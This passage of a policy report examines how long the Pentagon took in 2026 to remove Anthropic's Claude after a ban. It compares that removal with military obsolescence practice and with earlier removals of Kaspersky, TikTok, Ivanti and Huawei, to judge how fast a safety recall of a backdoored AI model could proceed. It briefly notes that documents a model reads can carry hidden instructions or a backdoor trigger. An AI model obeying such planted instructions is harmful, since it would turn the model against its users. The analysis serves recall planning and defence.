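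Not everyone resisted the removal. On March 20, Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs the Marine Corps' Project Dynamis, told Janes that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven. A service could commit early when its own leadership had made a clear decision.

**Few substitutes had approval for classified work.** When the ban began, Gemini and ChatGPT were available on the Pentagon's unclassified systems. xAI had just signed an agreement to put its model, Grok, on classified ones, but sources doubted that it would be an equivalent replacement for Claude, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals also began calling small defense AI companies such as Smack Technologies, which had 19 employees. In early June, more than three months after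 the order, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

The ban came on the eve of the war with Iran, and the military reportedly used Claude in operations there after Trump's order. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) attributed this to sources who spoke to CBS News, and Reuters' sources gave a similar account. The six-month phase-out allowed such use, and changing an intelligence system in the first weeks of a war would have been a considerable risk, so it is hard to read this as defiance. But it shows that the department was willing to rely in combat on a supplier it had just called a threat to national security.

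**Much of the work was custom-built.** Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, and developers elsewhere in the department stood to lose agents they had built. A central office can replace the model in a platform it controls, but it needs each user's cooperation to replace what that user built, and many of these users opposed the order.

### What the courts changed

On March 26, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's directive, Hegseth's directive and the designation made under one of the two supply chain laws. It restored the situation that existed before February 27, but Lin made clear that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could move to other suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, which suggests that the injunction barely disrupted its plans.

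On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the second law. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. So although the war slowed the removal of Claude inside the department, it helped the department defend the removal in court.

The injunction led to a partial return outside the Pentagon. Anthropic kept its federal contracts. News reports in April, which Judge Lin cites, said that the White House budget office was preparing to let agencies use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, and that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so one part of the department was reportedly adopting a new Anthropic model while others were removing an older one. This must have encouraged people who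 thought the ban would not last.

The injunction probably slowed the removal by giving contractors and staff another reason to wait. But it alone can't explain why the military missed its own deadline, since neither court barred the Pentagon from replacing Claude.

The final rulings came too late to affect the migration much. Judge Lin's permanent order of August 27 again left the Pentagon free to drop Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). By the time the appeals court upheld the blacklisting on September 25, most of the work had already moved off Claude (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

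### When Maven stopped using Claude

Michael gave the first public measure of progress on September 10. He told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved, and that "all of the Maven Smart Systems or Palantir work" had moved "months ago". He expected the rest to follow by the end of September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him but doesn't explain whether the 90% referred to systems, users or computing work. If he was counting systems, the remaining 10% could have included some of the most complicated ones.

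On October 5 the department confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC broke the story, which BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in Spanish. But the BBC's sources, including former military personnel and contractors, said Claude had been in active use for data analysis only the week before, according to the Russian-language news site Hronika.info (2026). The department had used Claude through Maven to analyze intelligence, so the sources' account is hard to reconcile with Michael's.

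Six days later, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that Claude had "already been replaced", with no effect on operations. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that the department was now using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as models with downloadable weights such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar did not make clear when the replacement happened.

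The accounts may be compatible, because Sankar said in the interview that people who build applications on Palantir's platform choose which model each application uses. Palantir could have moved its own parts of Maven off Claude by the summer while some users' applications continued to use it until late September. That would make Michael's account of Palantir's work consistent with what the BBC's sources saw in particular units.

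It is also possible that one side was wrong. Michael, who had written the memorandum calling Anthropic a threat, had reason to present the removal as nearly finished. The BBC's sources were anonymous, and those who had left the military may not have known exactly which system was still using the model. Claude was quite likely still in some use in late September, since Michael himself said that a tenth of the work had not moved. Whether Maven was still using it is unresolved.

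If Michael's "months" meant at least two, Claude was out of Maven by about July 10, within 133 days of the order. By the BBC sources' account, the removal took more than 210 days. Both figures are well below the 12 to 18 months that Joe Saunders of RunSafe Security predicted it would take to certify a whole new system.

The whole removal ended about five weeks late. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean summary of the BBC's report, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems but puts it at about two months, which doesn't fit the dates. The department confirmed the removal on October 5, and the last use of Claude may have been a few days earlier.

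### What it cost

Saunders said the cost of replacing Claude was "substantial" but gave no figure. The clearest evidence of lost productivity is that some staff went back to Excel in the first three weeks for work Claude had been doing. A senior official told Reuters that developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code, though the official thought they shouldn't have relied on a single tool.

By September, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster than either ChatGPT or Claude. In March, a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the developers had released new models in the meantime. The long phase-out helped by letting the Pentagon keep using Claude while it waited for better substitutes.

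Sankar's claim that operations did not suffer is compatible with the complaints about lost productivity, since an analyst can still finish a report on time by working late in Excel. But Sankar was describing his own company's product, and he said in the same interview that customers' ability to switch models had been driving Palantir's commercial growth. His claim would be more convincing with figures on how long tasks took before and after the change.

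Another official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. This comparison is a poor measure of the harm done by the removal, because the official attributed the difference to the lack of agents and other features on the department's GenAI.mil platform, and talks about adding Claude to that platform had already failed.

More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with worries about the ban. Anthropic told the court that, if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. Anthropic made these forecasts while trying to show that it had been harmed, and the injunction prevented a full test of them.

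### Whether Claude could return

Anthropic's rehearing petition was still undecided on November 20, when Morse wrote about it. The company argues that the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also says that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Seventeen former senior officials, including the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, filed a brief in support on October 20.

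Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon could still decline to buy Claude. Vincent reported that the two sides remained at an impasse over the same restrictions in late October. The military has also rebuilt its workflows around other models, so returning to Claude would require a second migration. Civilian agencies are freer to bring it back because Judge Lin's permanent order blocks Trump's directive against Claude.

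### What the case says about a safety recall

The civilian cut-offs show that agencies can block a hosted model within hours when senior leaders order it, even on a Friday afternoon and without a plan. They are useful evidence because a recall for a hidden backdoor would begin with the same step. But these agencies faced no penalty for breaking their own tools, and nobody has published an account of what their staff did in the following weeks.

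The 220 days are a less reliable guide, mainly because Claude kept running while the military replaced it, and could still be used for anything the new models couldn't yet do. If Claude had contained a backdoor, every task without an approved substitute would have had to stop or go back to people during a war. The case therefore makes a recall look much less disruptive than it would be.

The 2026 removal may also make a recall look slower than it needs to be. Staff who have a working tool and hope to keep it don't hurry to replace it. If the old model were switched off, they would have a strong reason to finish quickly, and senior officials could move engineers from other projects and accept more risk in the security reviews. Some offices probably also took longer than they needed to because they had 180 days.

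Because the customer ordered this removal, a recall started by a developer could take either more or less time. The department's leadership had already decided to remove Claude, so the 220 days include no time spent persuading it. A developer would first have to convince officials that the danger is real. Once officials agreed, though, they might meet less resistance than Hegseth did. Many of the people carrying out his order thought it wasteful and saw no fault in the model. Evidence of an actual backdoor would give them a reason to cooperate.

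Anthropic's offer to help is more typical of a recall, since a developer recalling its own model would also want to help. Executive Gov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* reports that Amodei repeatedly offered to assist with the change and promised to avoid disrupting military operations. The department might find such help hard to accept if it had publicly labeled the developer a supply chain risk, as it did in this case. It could dismiss a genuine warning about a defect as an attempt to disable the military's tools.

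The case was also easier than many recalls because the dispute concerned Anthropic's terms and reputation. Nobody had found a defect in the model, so the Pentagon had no safety reason to inspect old code and reports that Claude had helped write, or to prove that every copy of the weights was gone. Rivals' models were unaffected, whereas a weakness common to all the leading models would have left the Pentagon with no replacement, however long its deadline.

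## Why militaries keep using products their makers have dropped

The Pentagon gave up Claude because its leaders ordered it to. When a supplier stops making or supporting a product, nobody gives that order, and the military usually keeps using what it has. Its ships, aircraft and command systems stay in service for decades, while the companies that make their chips and software bring out new products every few years. Defense engineers have therefore developed many ways to keep these systems running without the original supplier. A developer that ends support for a model can't assume a military customer will stop using it.

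### How the Pentagon manages obsolescence

The Pentagon calls the problem "diminishing manufacturing sources and material shortages", or DMSMS. A Department of Defense (2020) policy instruction requires the department's programs to manage it for all parts, materials and software throughout a system's life. The main manual, the Defense Standardization Program Office's *SD-22* (2016), treats the problem as inevitable because defense systems outlive the technology inside them. According to Pethel, Kobren and Harrison (2026), in *What's New at DAU*, the January 2026 update changed only the description of management plans and the advice on equipment sold to foreign militaries; neither change concerns AI.

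A program that follows the guidebook lists the parts and software in its system and watches for notices that a maker is discontinuing any of them. It then predicts when stocks will run out and whether the loss would disable equipment. For commercial software, the program asks the vendor how long it will support the current version, whether another company could take over support afterwards, and whether the replacement will work with what the program already has.

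Software becomes obsolete differently from hardware. A radar with no spare chips will eventually fail, but an unsupported program keeps running, with bugs and security holes that nobody repairs. It may not stop working until something around it changes, such as the operating system. Engineers can also lose the ability to modify it once the tools for building and testing it have disappeared. SD-22 allows a manager to do nothing if the existing software "may be used indefinitely without any anticipated repercussions".

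### From a last purchase to a redesign

If doing nothing won't work, the manager works through a list of responses, starting with the simplest. In a last-time purchase, which SD-22 calls a life-of-need buy, the program buys enough of the item to last until the next upgrade or the system's retirement. But the guidebook warns that nobody can accurately predict how many parts a system will need, and the law requires a waiver to buy more than two years' stock.

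The next option is a substitute part. Simple substitutes need little testing, but engineers have to validate complex ones because their specifications differ from the original's. The program can also pay the supplier to keep making the part. For some discontinued microcircuits, the Defense Logistics Agency can make an emulation, a new chip that behaves like the old one. If none of these options works, engineers redesign the assembly that contains the part or replace a whole system, such as an aircraft's radar.

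*New DMSMS Resolutions* (Mandelbaum and Patterson, 2022) updated the guidebook's average costs. The times below and the cost of emulation come from an older study, *Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages (DMSMS) Non-Recurring Engineering (NRE) Cost Metric* (Shaw, Speyerer and Sandborn, 2010). The two studies sorted responses differently, so each time listed is for the closest matching response.

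| Response | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Last-time purchase | $5,999 | No figure |
| Simple substitute | $14,418 | 4 to 25 weeks |
| Complex substitute | $29,126 | 40 weeks |
| Paid extension of production or support | $29,197 | No figure |
| Emulation of a microcircuit | $73,000 (2011 dollars), plus the cost of fitting it into the system | 26 weeks |
| Redesign of the assembly around the part | $1,252,706 | 64 weeks |
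| Redesign or replacement of a major system | $11,792,758 | No figure |

The ranking of these costs is more reliable than the amounts. Shaw and colleagues estimated the cost of a complex substitute at $423,000, more than ten times the later figure, and found that many organizations had misclassified their cases. In the later data, a single unusual case raised the average cost of setting up a new source from $81,000 to $313,000.

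Even with this uncertainty, the costs explain why managers rarely choose to replace a system. SD-22 reports 4,562 cases from a 2014 Commerce Department survey. In two-thirds of them, the program used another part that its drawings already allowed or found a simple substitute. Only 4% required a redesign, but multiplying the number of cases by the average costs puts those redesigns at about four-fifths of the total cost.

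Managers also have reason to doubt a supplier who says a product has reached the end of its life. The maker of a radar on the B-1 bomber recommended a $350 million upgrade because parts were becoming obsolete. The program's analysts found little obsolescence and identified readily available alternatives to the affected parts. They estimated that this avoided $316 million in costs over ten years. This success story comes from a guidebook that promotes such work, and the full upgrade might never have gone ahead anyway. But a program office with this experience may suspect a sales pitch when an AI developer urges it to replace an old model, even if the developer's concern is safety.

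### The Navy's paid support for Windows XP

Microsoft released Windows XP in 2001 and ended regular support on April 8, 2014. *Hard Data on Windows XP Support Costs from the Navy* (Bekker, 2015) reports that the US Navy then relied on a one-year custom support agreement and began a second year as soon as the first expired in June 2015.

The second contract covered up to 100,000 workstations and also included old versions of Office and Microsoft's server software. It cost $9,149,000, or about $91 per workstation, and options could have raised the total to $30,842,980 by 2017, according to the Benton Institute's *Navy pays millions to keep using Windows XP*. The Navy had already removed XP from its main internal network, the Navy-Marine Corps Intranet, according to Defense One's *Navy forks over $9.1 million for XP support* (2015). The remaining machines were on ships and ashore.

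A Navy spokesman quoted by Fortune (2015) said many of the service's older applications depended on old Windows products and needed support until the Navy modernized or phased them out. The Navy could postpone that work for another year by paying $91 per machine. The Pentagon had the same difficulty with what its staff had built around Claude.

Microsoft's deadline gave the Navy a reason to replace XP quickly, but the company made the deadline less urgent by selling security fixes afterwards. If Microsoft had refused to sell them, the Navy could still have run XP with unrepaired security holes. An AI developer that wants customers to leave an old model would face the same choice. Selling extra support protects the customers who remain but also makes it easier for them to stay.

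### Floppy disks in nuclear command

The Strategic Automated Command and Control System carries messages between US nuclear command centers and forces in the field, and in a crisis it could deliver the president's order to launch missiles. Insinna reports in *The US nuclear forces’ Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system* that it used 8-inch floppy disks until June 2019, when the Air Force moved it to solid-state storage. The move came about 18 months late. After a government report criticized the old technology, the military had planned to replace the disks by the end of 2017, according to TechYes' *America’s nuclear forces finally drop ancient 8-inch floppy disk system* (2019).

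Even then, the Air Force replaced only the storage. PC Gamer's *The US Air Force has finally stopped using floppy disks* reported that the IBM Series/1 computer from the 1970s stayed in use. SD-22 recommends this approach, replacing the smallest part that solves the problem. The guidebook gives copying software from unreadable floppy disks to a CD as an example of its cheapest kind of fix.

Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron ran the system, thought its age was an advantage. "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address," he said (The Washington Times, 2019). Isolation does prevent most remote attacks, but it does not stop an insider or someone who tampers with a replacement part. His argument also gives the Air Force less reason to replace the system quickly.

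Officials could make the same argument for an old AI model on an air-gapped system, but it would be weaker. The documents a model reads for intelligence work come from outside the system and can contain hidden instructions or a backdoor trigger.

### The missing manuals for the F-35

The US government depends on the makers of the F-35 fighter because it never obtained much of the technical data it needs to maintain the aircraft on its own. The US military has more than 800 F-35s and expects to run the program until 2088, at an estimated sustainment cost of $1.6 trillion. The F-35 is still in production, and its makers have not withdrawn anything.

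According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), US F-35s could perform at least one of their missions 67% of the time in fiscal year 2021 but only 44% of the time in 2025. They could perform all of their missions 25% of the time. GAO has warned about the missing data since 2014, when it recommended that the department work out which data it owned, which it needed and what the rest would cost. The department agreed but has not finished doing so. By 2023, many projects to improve maintenance had never started because the data cost too much or negotiations with suppliers took too long. In 2025, GAO reported that maintainers could not repair significant corrosion without help from contractors.

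Maintainers at one location told GAO they had so little information that "they do not fully understand the aircraft or how to troubleshoot common problems", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In March 2025, the Pentagon still did not own an illustrated breakdown of the aircraft's parts, according to The Maritime Executive.

GAO blames shortages of spare parts, slow repairs and poor planning, as well as missing data, for the aircraft being so often out of action. In 2025, the program office began a recovery plan that needs about $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend through 2031. The plan aims to have the aircraft able to perform at least one mission 80% of the time by 2030, but it does not resolve the problem of access to technical data.

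Paying the contractors for results did not solve the problem either. From 2020 to 2023, the program office offered incentive fees for keeping aircraft fully ready, but a contractor could earn part of the fees at readiness levels below what the military services required. The government had few alternatives if it was dissatisfied, because the contractors had the information anyone else would need to do the work.

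The problem is wider than one aircraft. According to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), the department generally buys some rights to contractors' designs and manuals when it buys a weapon, and it can't maintain the weapon without those rights. Officials told GAO that contractors own the technical data for certain components of the Virginia-class submarine. A program that leaves these rights out of the first contract has to negotiate for them later, when it has no other supplier.

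### Old systems in civilian agencies

Civilian agencies also keep old technology for a long time, even though few of their systems have to withstand war. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, about 80% of it to run and maintain existing systems, according to GAO's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization* (2025).

In 2019, GAO named the ten old federal systems most urgently in need of replacement or modernization. Six years later, agencies had finished work on three, and the other seven were between 23 and 59 years old, FedScoop reported. GAO made a new list of 11 systems in 2025. Eight used outdated programming languages, seven had known security vulnerabilities and four relied on hardware or software that its maker no longer supported, according to MeriTalk.

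GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) found that only three of the 11 systems had complete modernization plans. A complete plan includes milestones, a description of the work and details of what will happen to the old system. Seven of the eight systems without one were reportedly already being modernized. An agency can therefore spend years building a replacement without deciding when to shut down the original.

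The savings from replacing old systems also come late. By June 2025, the government's Technology Modernization Fund had invested about $1.03 billion in 68 projects. Eleven of them had saved a combined $13.5 million, according to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026), though 24 were expected to save $1.06 billion eventually. A manager who has to find money this year can easily decide to keep the old system for another year. A House bill introduced in April 2026, H.R. 8408, would require agencies to list all their old systems and write five-year plans for updating or retiring them, according to CGI, a contractor that sells such work.

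### A copied model needs no spare parts

Some of the reasons militaries keep old products apply even more strongly to AI models. A file of weights does not wear out, and an agency that holds the file can copy it at almost no cost. One working copy and a backup serve the same purpose as a last-time purchase, and the agency does not have to predict how many it will use. If the agency also has its own computers, it can keep running the model for years after the developer stops supporting it or goes out of business.

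The computers that run large models do become obsolete, because manufacturers eventually discontinue the specialized processors and the software those processors need. The agency can stockpile processors, as it would parts for a radar, or move the weights to newer machines. Moving the weights doesn't change them, but different processors can round calculations differently, so the model may sometimes give a different answer to the same prompt. The agency would have to test it again. SD-22 describes a similar problem with signal-processing software, which can fail on a new processor, even a faster one, because the software's timing has changed.

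Paid support would also do less for an old AI model than it did for Windows XP, because a developer can't send out small repairs as Microsoft did. The developer could offer advice and perhaps better filters, but the faults in the model's weights would remain. An agency could therefore pay for support and still be running a model that its maker knows is defective.

### A hosted model can disappear on schedule

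When support for a hosted model ends, customers often have to stop using it because they have no copy of their own to keep running, unlike the Navy with XP. The usual notice periods are also much shorter than the time the military has taken to replace most of its old technology.

A large customer could still ask the host for an exception. The XP contracts suggest the military would pay for one, and a host might agree if the price covered the processors it would otherwise use for newer models. An exception would probably be easier to get on a classified network, where the military is the main customer and whether the old version stays can depend on one agency's needs. The price should rise over time as fewer customers share the cost of keeping the old model available. The rising price would help a developer that wants to retire a model, but it would work much too slowly for a safety recall.

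### Owning the weights is not enough to repair them

An agency with its own copy of a model is in a similar position to the F-35's maintainers. It can use the model, retrain it for a particular task or put filters around it, but it probably lacks the training data, the training software and the developer's test results. Without these, it will struggle to find the cause of a fault.

Buying these materials would help less than buying the F-35's manuals. A mechanic with the right manual can repair a corroded panel, but even a model's developer cannot trace most of the model's behavior to particular numbers in the file. Another company would need enormous computing power to retrain the model from the original data.

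The most useful information for replacing a model is about the agency's own work, including its prompts, test cases and records of which answers were good. Defense figures show how much this kind of information can be worth. Mandelbaum and Patterson estimate that developing a replacement part costs $879,821 on average when technical data for the old one exists and $1,915,676 when it does not. If an integrator owns the prompts and tests, the agency may be able to switch model developers easily but find it very hard to leave the integrator.

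### Rivals make a model easier to leave

Only Lockheed Martin makes the F-35, and its competitors cannot deliver an equivalent aircraft on short notice. AI developers sell products that do much the same work, so a government can look for a substitute before it considers a redesign. The Pentagon had been locked in to Claude largely because it had approved so few models for its classified networks, and it could approve more far faster than it could develop a new fighter.

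The Pentagon took 220 days, or about 31 weeks, to replace Claude, far less time than it takes to replace whole systems. In the defense figures, approving a substitute part takes about as long as replacing Claude did, at 25 weeks for an ordinary part and 40 for a complex one. This similarity may be a coincidence, since one part and a department-wide AI model are very different.

Keeping an old AI model is also a disadvantage because rival models improve so quickly. An office that used Windows XP in 2015 could still do most of what it had done ten years earlier, but an analyst with a two-year-old AI model will probably ask for a newer one before anyone orders the change.

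This pressure is weaker for routine work. If a model sorts incoming forms well enough, a better one adds little, and the agency would have to pay to test the new model and get its system approved again. A contractor paid to keep the service running has even less reason to risk a change. Old models are therefore likely to last longest in small automated tasks inside larger products, which agencies also have the most trouble finding.

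These leftover models pose a particular danger because the developer has little reason to keep testing a version it no longer sells, even as outsiders find new ways to attack it. A fault could go unnoticed for years, and nobody would start a recall until someone found it.

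## How long other ordered removals took

Governments had ordered other products off their systems before Claude, including antivirus software, a phone app, remote-access devices and telephone equipment. The fastest order gave agencies two days, while British phone companies are still removing Huawei equipment more than six years after their government told them to. Most of the difference comes from how much people had to rebuild before they could remove the old product.

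### Software that an administrator can uninstall

On September 13, 2017, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove products made by Kaspersky, a Moscow-based antivirus company. DHS feared that Russian intelligence could force the company to help, and antivirus software can read almost everything on a computer. Kaspersky denied any improper ties.

DHS's order, *BOD 17-01*, gave agencies 30 days to find the products and 60 days to submit a removal plan. They had to start carrying out the plan on day 90 and then report every 30 days until all the products were removed. DHS set no final date, though some news reports treated day 90 as the deadline for finishing.

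By mid-November, 96 of 102 agencies had reported what they found, and DHS was helping the other six, all very small, according to Fortune (2017). Nextgov's *Kaspersky Software Found at 15% of Federal Agencies* (2017) reported that about 15% of agencies had Kaspersky software, and that most of these had received it in a larger security package without choosing it.

The removal itself was quick. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) followed 12 agencies. Ten found none of the software, one removed it before the 60-day planning deadline, and one finished on December 6, 84 days after the order. By April 2018, about seven months after the order, every civilian agency had removed the products or attested that it had none. Only the slowest agencies therefore took about seven months, and most of the others had nothing to remove.

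The DHS order left out the harder part of the job, which was removing Kaspersky code from other companies' products. It also did not apply to national security systems. The Pentagon had issued its own order on August 3, 2017, and told Congress that it had searched its systems and found no Kaspersky products, according to CyberScoop. In December, Congress extended the ban to contractors. In May 2018, when the agencies had all reported success, Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen told senators that contractors were still searching. The Washington Times (2018) quoted her as saying that many "weren't even aware that they had Kaspersky on their systems". She wanted the power to pause a contract as soon as a supplier's software became a concern.

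TikTok was easier to remove because almost no government work depended on it. Congress banned the Chinese-owned video app from federal devices in December 2022, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. On February 27, 2023, the White House budget office gave agencies 30 days to remove it. The Pentagon and several other departments had already banned it. Agencies manage most work phones centrally, so an administrator can delete an app from thousands at once.

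But months after the deadline, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that criminal investigators at the IRS could still open TikTok's website on some of their devices. An agency that removes a chatbot from its menu could make the same mistake if staff can still reach the model through a browser.

### Devices at the edge of a network

The fastest order in this group concerned Ivanti Connect Secure, a device that lets staff log in to their office network remotely. Attackers were already exploiting it. On January 10, 2024, Ivanti disclosed two flaws that together let an attacker take control of the device. CISA first gave civilian agencies until January 22 to install the company's temporary fix, but some attackers then found ways around it.

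On January 31, CISA's *ED 24-01* (2024) required agencies to disconnect all Ivanti Connect Secure devices, and a related product, Policy Secure, within about two days, by 11:59 p.m. on February 2. The order made no exception for agencies whose staff had no other way to log in.

On February 9, CISA told any agencies that had not disconnected their devices to do so immediately, so some may have missed the deadline. CISA required status reports on February 5, February 14 and March 1, and promised senior officials a summary by June.

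Agencies could reconnect a device instead of replacing it, once they had reset it, installed a repaired version of the software, which Ivanti supplied free, and changed the passwords and digital keys the device had handled. But CISA warned that a skilled attacker might keep access after a factory reset, and told agencies to assume that the attackers already had the passwords of accounts linked to the devices. Disconnecting a device stopped further attacks through it but did not remove an attacker who had already moved elsewhere in the network.

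Of these cases, Ivanti's most resembles a safety recall of an AI model. The product had a real defect, its maker admitted it and helped with the repair, and customers switched the product off before they had a substitute. The main difference is that Ivanti could repair its existing software, releasing the first updates three weeks after it disclosed the flaws, while a developer that finds a backdoor in a model may have to train a new one.

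Repairing or replacing such equipment can take much longer than unplugging it. In an earlier order, issued in September 2016, DHS gave agencies 45 days to deal with weaknesses in firewalls and other network devices. Agencies had fixed about half of the more than 11,000 affected devices after six months, and they reported the last ones done in October 2018, nearly two years late. Officials told GAO that agencies had to replace large numbers of old devices that their makers no longer supported, and that some devices were critical to an agency's mission. Of the 12 agencies GAO examined, five met the deadline and two could not show that they had ever finished.

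### Equipment built into a phone network

Congress decided in March 2020 that small US phone and internet companies should remove equipment made by the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, at the government's expense. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs the program, known as "rip and replace". It approved the companies' applications in July 2022. They totaled $4.98 billion, but Congress had provided $1.9 billion, so the FCC could promise each company only 39.5% of its approved costs.

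The companies waited almost three years for the rest. In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. The first payments from the loan, in May 2025, started a new one-year deadline. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*, the FCC repaid the loan from a spectrum auction in June 2026.

Removal was slow even with full funding. Most companies had until May 8, 2026, to finish. By mid-June, companies had certified completion for 53 of 126 applications, or 42%, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The share of companies reporting trouble getting replacement equipment had doubled in six months, from about 17% to 35%. Others lacked workers or permits, or could not work because of the weather.

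The FCC gave more than two dozen recipients extra time in May, most until November 8. Four more received extensions about a month later, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions* reported. The FCC said in May that it expected no further extensions to be necessary, but in September its *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026) granted second extensions to four companies, one until March 2027. One large company, Level 3, received its money later than the rest and has until May 2027.

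The individual requests explain the delays better than the totals do. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), the order granting the May extensions, describes them one by one:

- TelAlaska had to send its equipment to remote Alaskan sites on barges that run only from about May to September.
- Point Broadband could not remove the Huawei routers at its own sites until it had replaced equipment in the homes of 1,500 customers, who had to let its workers in.
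- Pine Telephone began installing a new central router and found that it did not work with the rest of the network.
- Gogo, which provides internet service to aircraft, could not run its old and new networks at the same time. It had to test the new software, fly with it and get it certified by the aviation regulator before switching the whole country over, and its supplier was many months late with the software.

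Some companies removed all their Chinese equipment long before they could finish replacing it. Nemont Telephone had removed and disposed of its equipment by early 2026 but did not expect its new network to be complete until November. The national security risk at Nemont had ended, although the FCC still counted the project as unfinished. Other companies were still using the old equipment to carry customers' calls.

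Britain gave its phone companies much longer. On July 14, 2020, the government banned them from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had. Ministers estimated that this decision and earlier limits on Huawei would together cost up to £2 billion and delay the country's 5G network by two to three years. The companies had to pay for the removal themselves.

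The government made the order legally binding in October 2022, when it sent formal directions to 35 companies. It also postponed the deadline for removing Huawei from the core of each network, where the most sensitive functions are, from January to December 2023. BT, the largest operator, still missed the new deadline for part of its older 2G and 3G traffic. The final deadline is more than a year away.

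### A ban that works through contracts

Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act restricted purchases and contracts but set no date by which agencies had to remove equipment they already owned. The law, signed on August 13, 2018, covers equipment from Huawei and ZTE and, for some uses, from three other Chinese companies that make radios and cameras. From August 2019, agencies could not buy the equipment. From August 2020, they could not sign or renew contracts with companies that used it, even if the equipment had nothing to do with the government's work.

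Contractors had two years to prepare for the second ban, but the government published the detailed rule only about a month before the ban took effect. Officials estimated the rule would cost contractors more than $10 billion in the first year. An agency head could give a contractor one waiver, lasting until August 2022 at the latest. To get it, the contractor had to justify the delay, list the banned equipment in its supply chain and submit a plan for removing it. The director of national intelligence could grant separate waivers, and gave the Pentagon a short one, until September 30, 2020, for low-risk purchases.

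The government relies on contractors to declare that they don't use the banned equipment. A contractor has to make a "reasonable inquiry", which does not require an audit. If it finds any of the equipment during a contract, it must report it within one business day. A false declaration can lead to heavy penalties, but a contractor that doesn't know what its suppliers have installed can sign in good faith and be wrong, as many were about Kaspersky.

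### What explains the difference

The table lists the cases by what had to be removed, from software to infrastructure, with Section 889 last.

| Case | Ordered | Deadline | Completion or latest status | Cost | How officials checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok on federal devices | February 27, 2023 | 30 days | In force; no public completion date | No public total | Agencies' own controls, some audits |
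| Kaspersky | September 13, 2017 | Removal to begin on day 90 | Agencies reported clear by April 2018 | No public total | Agencies' reports |
| Claude at the Pentagon | February 27, 2026 | September 1 or 2, 2026 | Confirmed on October 5, 2026 | No public total | The Pentagon's own statement |
| Ivanti | January 31, 2024 | February 2, 2024 | Possible stragglers on February 9 | Free upgrade, plus staff time | Agencies' reports |
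| Network devices | September 27, 2016 | 45 days | October 2018 | No public total | Agencies' reports |
| US carriers' Huawei and ZTE equipment | Law in March 2020, funding approved in July 2022 | May 8, 2026, for most | 42% of applications complete in June 2026; extensions into 2027 | $4.98 billion approved | Certificates, audits and inspections |
| Huawei in British 5G | July 14, 2020 | End of 2027 | Under way | Up to £2 billion, with earlier limits | Government and the regulator, Ofcom |
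| Section 889 | August 13, 2018 | One year for purchases, two for contractors' own use | In force; no end date | Over $10 billion in the first year (estimate) | Contractors' declarations |

Three conditions might explain these times: what kind of product it was, whether a substitute was available, and whether anyone provided money.

| What people had to do | Cases | Substitute | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
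| Disconnect a device | Ivanti | Not required | None provided | Two days allowed |
| Uninstall software | TikTok, Kaspersky | Easy to find or unnecessary | Existing budgets | One to seven months |
| Replace software and the work built on it | Claude | Few approved at first | Existing budgets | About seven months |
| Repair or replace devices | Network devices | Available, but slow to install | Existing budgets | About two years |
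| Rebuild infrastructure | US carriers, British 5G | Available, but scarce or slow to install | Late in the US, none in Britain | Four to more than seven years |

How long a removal took depended most on the kind of product. Rebuilding phone networks has taken years, while agencies uninstalled an antivirus program in months or less. Removal can be slow even when substitutes are on the market. Throughout the US program to replace Huawei equipment, other manufacturers sold suitable replacements, but companies still had to obtain them, make them work with the rest of their networks and install them. One company, NfinityLink, faced a wait of up to 12 months because data centers were buying the same equipment.

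The effect of funding is harder to judge. The US funding shortage surely caused delay, since a small rural company can't pay for a new network without knowing it will be reimbursed. But most of the projects were still incomplete a year after the FCC had promised to cover all approved costs. Only the infrastructure removals were expensive enough to need special funding, so these cases don't show how much it would have sped up the others.

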